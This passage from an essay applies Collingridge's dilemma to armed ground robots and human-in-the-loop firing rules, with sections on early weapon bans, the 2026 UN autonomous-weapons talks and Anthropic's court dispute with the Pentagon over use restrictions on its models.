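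Flexible wording also helps only if people learn from using it. The Pentagon's senior reviewers may have built up a record of what counted as appropriate for each weapon, but they have not published one. Collingridge thought that bad commitments survive when nobody outside can examine them. Genus and Stirling give his example of Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings determined a safe exposure limit that turned out to be wrong. A similar error could last a long time if only an armed robot's builders and prospective buyers see its test results.

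So the wording was a sound response to ignorance about machines, but it mostly postponed the question of who decides to kill. Ignorance may not have been the main reason for it, since an official who wanted the option of autonomous weapons would have chosen much the same words.

### What has become hard to change

By 2026 governments know much more about the technology and have invested much more in it. Ukraine's ground robots complete about 25,000 missions a month, nearly all of them unarmed, and its factories are building tens of thousands of robots. A new US command for autonomous warfare has deadlines to meet. Russia and Ukraine are learning from each other's machines.

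Most of this investment is in remotely controlled robots. In the best-documented Ukrainian attacks, operators apparently chose the targets, which means the army has trained crews, flown relay drones and bought satellite terminals to keep those operators in contact with the robots. So far, then, entrenchment partly favours the human-in-the-loop requirement, because an army that has already paid for operators loses little by promising to use them.

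That could change if an army starts to use fewer operators. Suppose it has 1,000 armed robots on duty around the clock, and each operator works an eight-hour shift. With one operator per robot, it needs 3,000 operators. If the robots can fire on their own and one person supervises ten of them, it needs 300. If the army runs its robots this way for a few years and then decides to restore the requirement, it must find and train 2,700 more people. It also needs enough radio capacity for 1,000 live video feeds, when it may have planned for 100. Changing the software might take an afternoon, but adding the people and radio capacity could take a year or more, and the robots would be of limited use in the meantime.

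Armed ground robots are easy to replace. Collingridge listed long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure as signs of an inflexible technology. A tracked robot with a machine gun has hardly any of these traits, unlike nuclear power, which has all of them. If armed robots become difficult to control, the reasons will probably be competition and staffing more than money already spent on hardware.

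### A rule that exists in software

The requirement can be implemented in a few lines of code that stop the gun from firing without a fresh order from an operator. An army that discovers its robots are killing the wrong people can add those lines to every robot overnight, which is close to ideal by Collingridge's standard of easy correction.

An army can delete the lines just as quickly. The American reversal on submarine warfare after Pearl Harbor took effect only once submarines had put to sea, but a robot already at the front would need only a software update. The army may delete the lines when it is losing, which is also when it has the least time to test how the robots will behave without them.

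Outsiders would also struggle to tell which version of the software a robot was running. An inspector can count missiles or measure a gun barrel, but a robot that waits for its operator looks the same as one that doesn't. Even a video of the robot shooting somebody would not show whether a person had given the order. The army that owns the robot can therefore change the rule easily, while everybody else has very little control over it.

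Engineers could narrow that gap by making the rule harder to remove than to apply. For example, they could separate the firing circuit from the robot's main computer and make it work only with a code from the operator's handset. To remove the operator from the decision, technicians would then have to open every robot and replace a part. The robot could also keep a sealed record of each order to fire, so investigators could check who had given it.

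This deliberately gives up some flexibility. If soldiers were dying because of the requirement, the army would take weeks to lift it instead of hours. That delay seems acceptable, because a weapon that will choose people to shoot should be tested for at least a few weeks anyway. A commander whose robots are being heavily jammed during that time may disagree.

### Objections to the dilemma

Some scholars think the dilemma makes control sound harder than it is. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, accepts that there is a tradeoff between knowledge and control but points to decades in which rich democracies managed many dangerous technologies well. Regulators often started late but caught up, as when they made manufacturers clean up car exhaust after letting millions of dirty cars onto the roads.

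Even nuclear power, which Collingridge regarded as the clearest case of his dilemma, has killed far fewer people than its critics feared. The article cites a projection of about 4,000 early cancer deaths from Chernobyl in 1986, and compares this with an estimated 13,200 deaths in 2010 alone from pollution from American coal-fired power stations.

The article separates risks that societies have managed well from those they have found difficult. One manageable kind comes from new machines that do harm in familiar ways. People can understand the sulphur coming out of a factory chimney even if they don't understand the new process that produces it. Much of the danger from armed robots is of this kind. In 2012 engineers already understood how far a bullet travels, how a loose wire can move a turret and why a radio fails behind a hill, so the Pentagon knew more about the risks than a simple reading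 of the dilemma implies.

Another manageable kind comes from complicated systems with many layers of protection, such as airliners and nuclear plants. Skilled organisations run these systems at a limited number of sites or to common designs, and almost everyone agrees that an accident would be terrible. The Phalanx guns on warships roughly fit this description, but thousands of cheap robots repaired in barns by exhausted soldiers do not.

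The dilemma fits software that chooses targets much better than it fits the vehicle and its gun, because the software's risks look more like those the article describes as hard to manage. Some of those risks depend on how people respond to a technology, and an enemy will respond to an autonomous gun by jamming it, deceiving it or provoking it into shooting villagers. Others come from capabilities that are widely spread and loosely defined. The same vision program might help a robot drive around a crater, find a wounded soldier or aim at a man with a rifle, so a government cannot restrict the dangerous use by banning the program.

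Genus and Stirling report a different criticism, that Collingridge separated technology from society too sharply and left only two moments to act, early or late. In practice, people keep changing a machine while they develop it. Two changes to armed robots needed neither a treaty nor perfect foresight. Foster-Miller doubled the wiring on SWORDS after it moved without a command, and the designers of MAARS added a lockout to stop it from firing at its operator.

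Collingridge wanted the people whom a technology affects to have some influence over it, but Genus and Stirling object that he did not explain how to identify them or give them any power. This is especially awkward for armed robots, because the people with most at stake are civilians who live where the next war will be, and they have no vote in the country that writes the rule.

### Weapons that states restricted early

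In a seminar at Oxford University, Neil Renic of the University of Hamburg distinguished three times to regulate a weapon: before anyone has used it in battle, while its use is new and limited, and after long and widespread use. Remotely operated ground robots are moving from the second stage to the third in Ukraine. Ground robots that choose human targets themselves still seem to be in the first, since there are no reliable reports of one, though aerial drones that do so have probably reached the second.

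The best-known early success is the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently. Sweden and Switzerland had campaigned for it since 1986, but most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. In early 1995, two types of laser that could blind soldiers went on sale. Governments began to take the problem seriously and agreed on a ban that year.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019), a post on its law blog that does not represent the organisation's official position, drew a lesson from this about the Collingridge dilemma. It argued that campaigners have their best chance during a "viability window", when a working weapon is clearly about to arrive but no army has used it yet. Governments don't believe in the danger before this window, and some of them own the weapon after it.

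The comparison has an important weakness. Armies expected little from blinding lasers, and the American government cancelled its own programme before the ban, whereas many governments expect a great deal from autonomous weapons. The ICRC post also conceded that permanent blindness horrifies people in a way that an autonomous gun may not, since its bullets do the same damage as those fired by a person.

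Aerial bombing may be the closer parallel. In 1899, delegates at The Hague agreed to ban dropping explosives from balloons for five years, because the balloons of the time were too inaccurate. Collingridge's remedy might suggest a cautious, temporary rule of this kind. But when the states met again in 1907, several thought that aircraft would soon be useful to them, and too few ratified a renewal for it to have much effect. An Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in 1911. By 1918, all the major powers in the First World War had bombed enemy cities.

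The expiry date thus gave governments a convenient time to abandon the rule. The early efforts gave later lawyers something to build on and made governments feel obliged to justify bombing that they might otherwise not have explained, but did little for the people living in the cities. A human-in-the-loop requirement with an expiry date would carry the same risk unless it stayed in force until governments agreed on a replacement.

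### The United Nations talks

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that also bans blinding lasers. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin by the end of 2026. The treaty's members held a review conference in Geneva that November, their best opportunity to meet his deadline.

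Before the meeting, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The treaty has 128 members, so if all 98 states belong to it, about three-quarters of the members wanted binding rules.

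But the members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how successive drafts weakened the proposal. It first called for negotiations on a legally binding protocol, to finish by 2028. By Thursday evening the text offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday "protocol" became "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain, and overnight it became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning the draft still included a commitment to negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

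Løvold favours a treaty and publishes with Lex International, which campaigns for one, so his scornful tone is unsurprising. The outcome he describes matches the Associated Press account in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, called this a significant achievement but admitted that it could also be seen as falling short.

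The two accounts differ slightly on who was responsible. Løvold blames Russia for the final cuts, and both Russia and the United States for weakening the text before that. In the ABC News report, activists accuse both countries of blocking stronger language, and the advocacy groups complain mainly about Russia. Either country could have stopped a binding mandate alone.

The conference is a partial test of the viability window. As the 2019 post predicted, the approach of real weapons seems to have persuaded many governments to support a treaty. But it also gave the strongest military powers more to lose, and the consensus rule let them block the others. Collingridge's dilemma usually concerns a whole society that learns too late, whereas here most governments thought they knew enough to begin and a few disagreed.

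The majority could still write a treaty elsewhere, as other groups of states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. No country could veto it, but any country could stay out, as the United States, Russia and China have done with both of those treaties. Supporters argue that a ban can stigmatise a weapon even among countries that never sign, and the ICRC post made this argument about autonomous weapons. But stigma has limits when a country feels threatened. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the mine treaty.

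Even a binding protocol might not have contained the rule that the American officers wanted in 2013. "Prohibitions and restrictions" could mean anything from a ban on machines that target people to a requirement to test them carefully. Delegates would have had to settle the meaning in negotiations, which they failed to start.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies AI can also try to set a limit by refusing to sell it for certain uses. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

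The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Officials normally use this label for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage or spy on military systems, and it can shut a company out of defence work. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, with mixed results so far.

In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one version of the designation was unconstitutional because the government had used it to retaliate against Anthropic for its speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply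 Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The cases are about how the government may treat a supplier, and neither ruling determines whether a machine may choose whom to kill. The August ruling protects a company from retaliation for arguing publicly for a limit, but it does not oblige the Pentagon to accept the company's terms. The September ruling makes it riskier for other suppliers to insist on similar terms.

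The government's argument has some merit. A commander should not have to wonder whether a company will change or withdraw a program during a battle, and Starlink's decision to cut off Russian users in February showed what a supplier can do to an army that depends on it. But a promise not to use Claude in a certain kind of weapon does not give Anthropic the ability to turn Claude off. The Pentagon could accept the promise and still insist on running its own copy of the model, which the company could not alter without permission.

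The White House has since included a provision in NSPM-11, its June memorandum, against companies turning off AI that the military depends on. The provision weakens one of the few limits that outsiders could impose after an army had built its operations around a product. A supplier that wants restrictions now has to obtain them before it signs the contract, when the customer can still go to a competitor.

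Anthropic's terms would also have covered only Anthropic's products. A small ground robot is more likely to carry a compact program trained to recognise people and vehicles than a general model like Claude, and an army can write such a program itself, buy it from a company with looser terms or adapt one from the internet. Claude is better suited to headquarters work, such as sorting intelligence and recommending targets. A supplier's refusal might therefore slow a planning staff considerably without affecting the armed robots.
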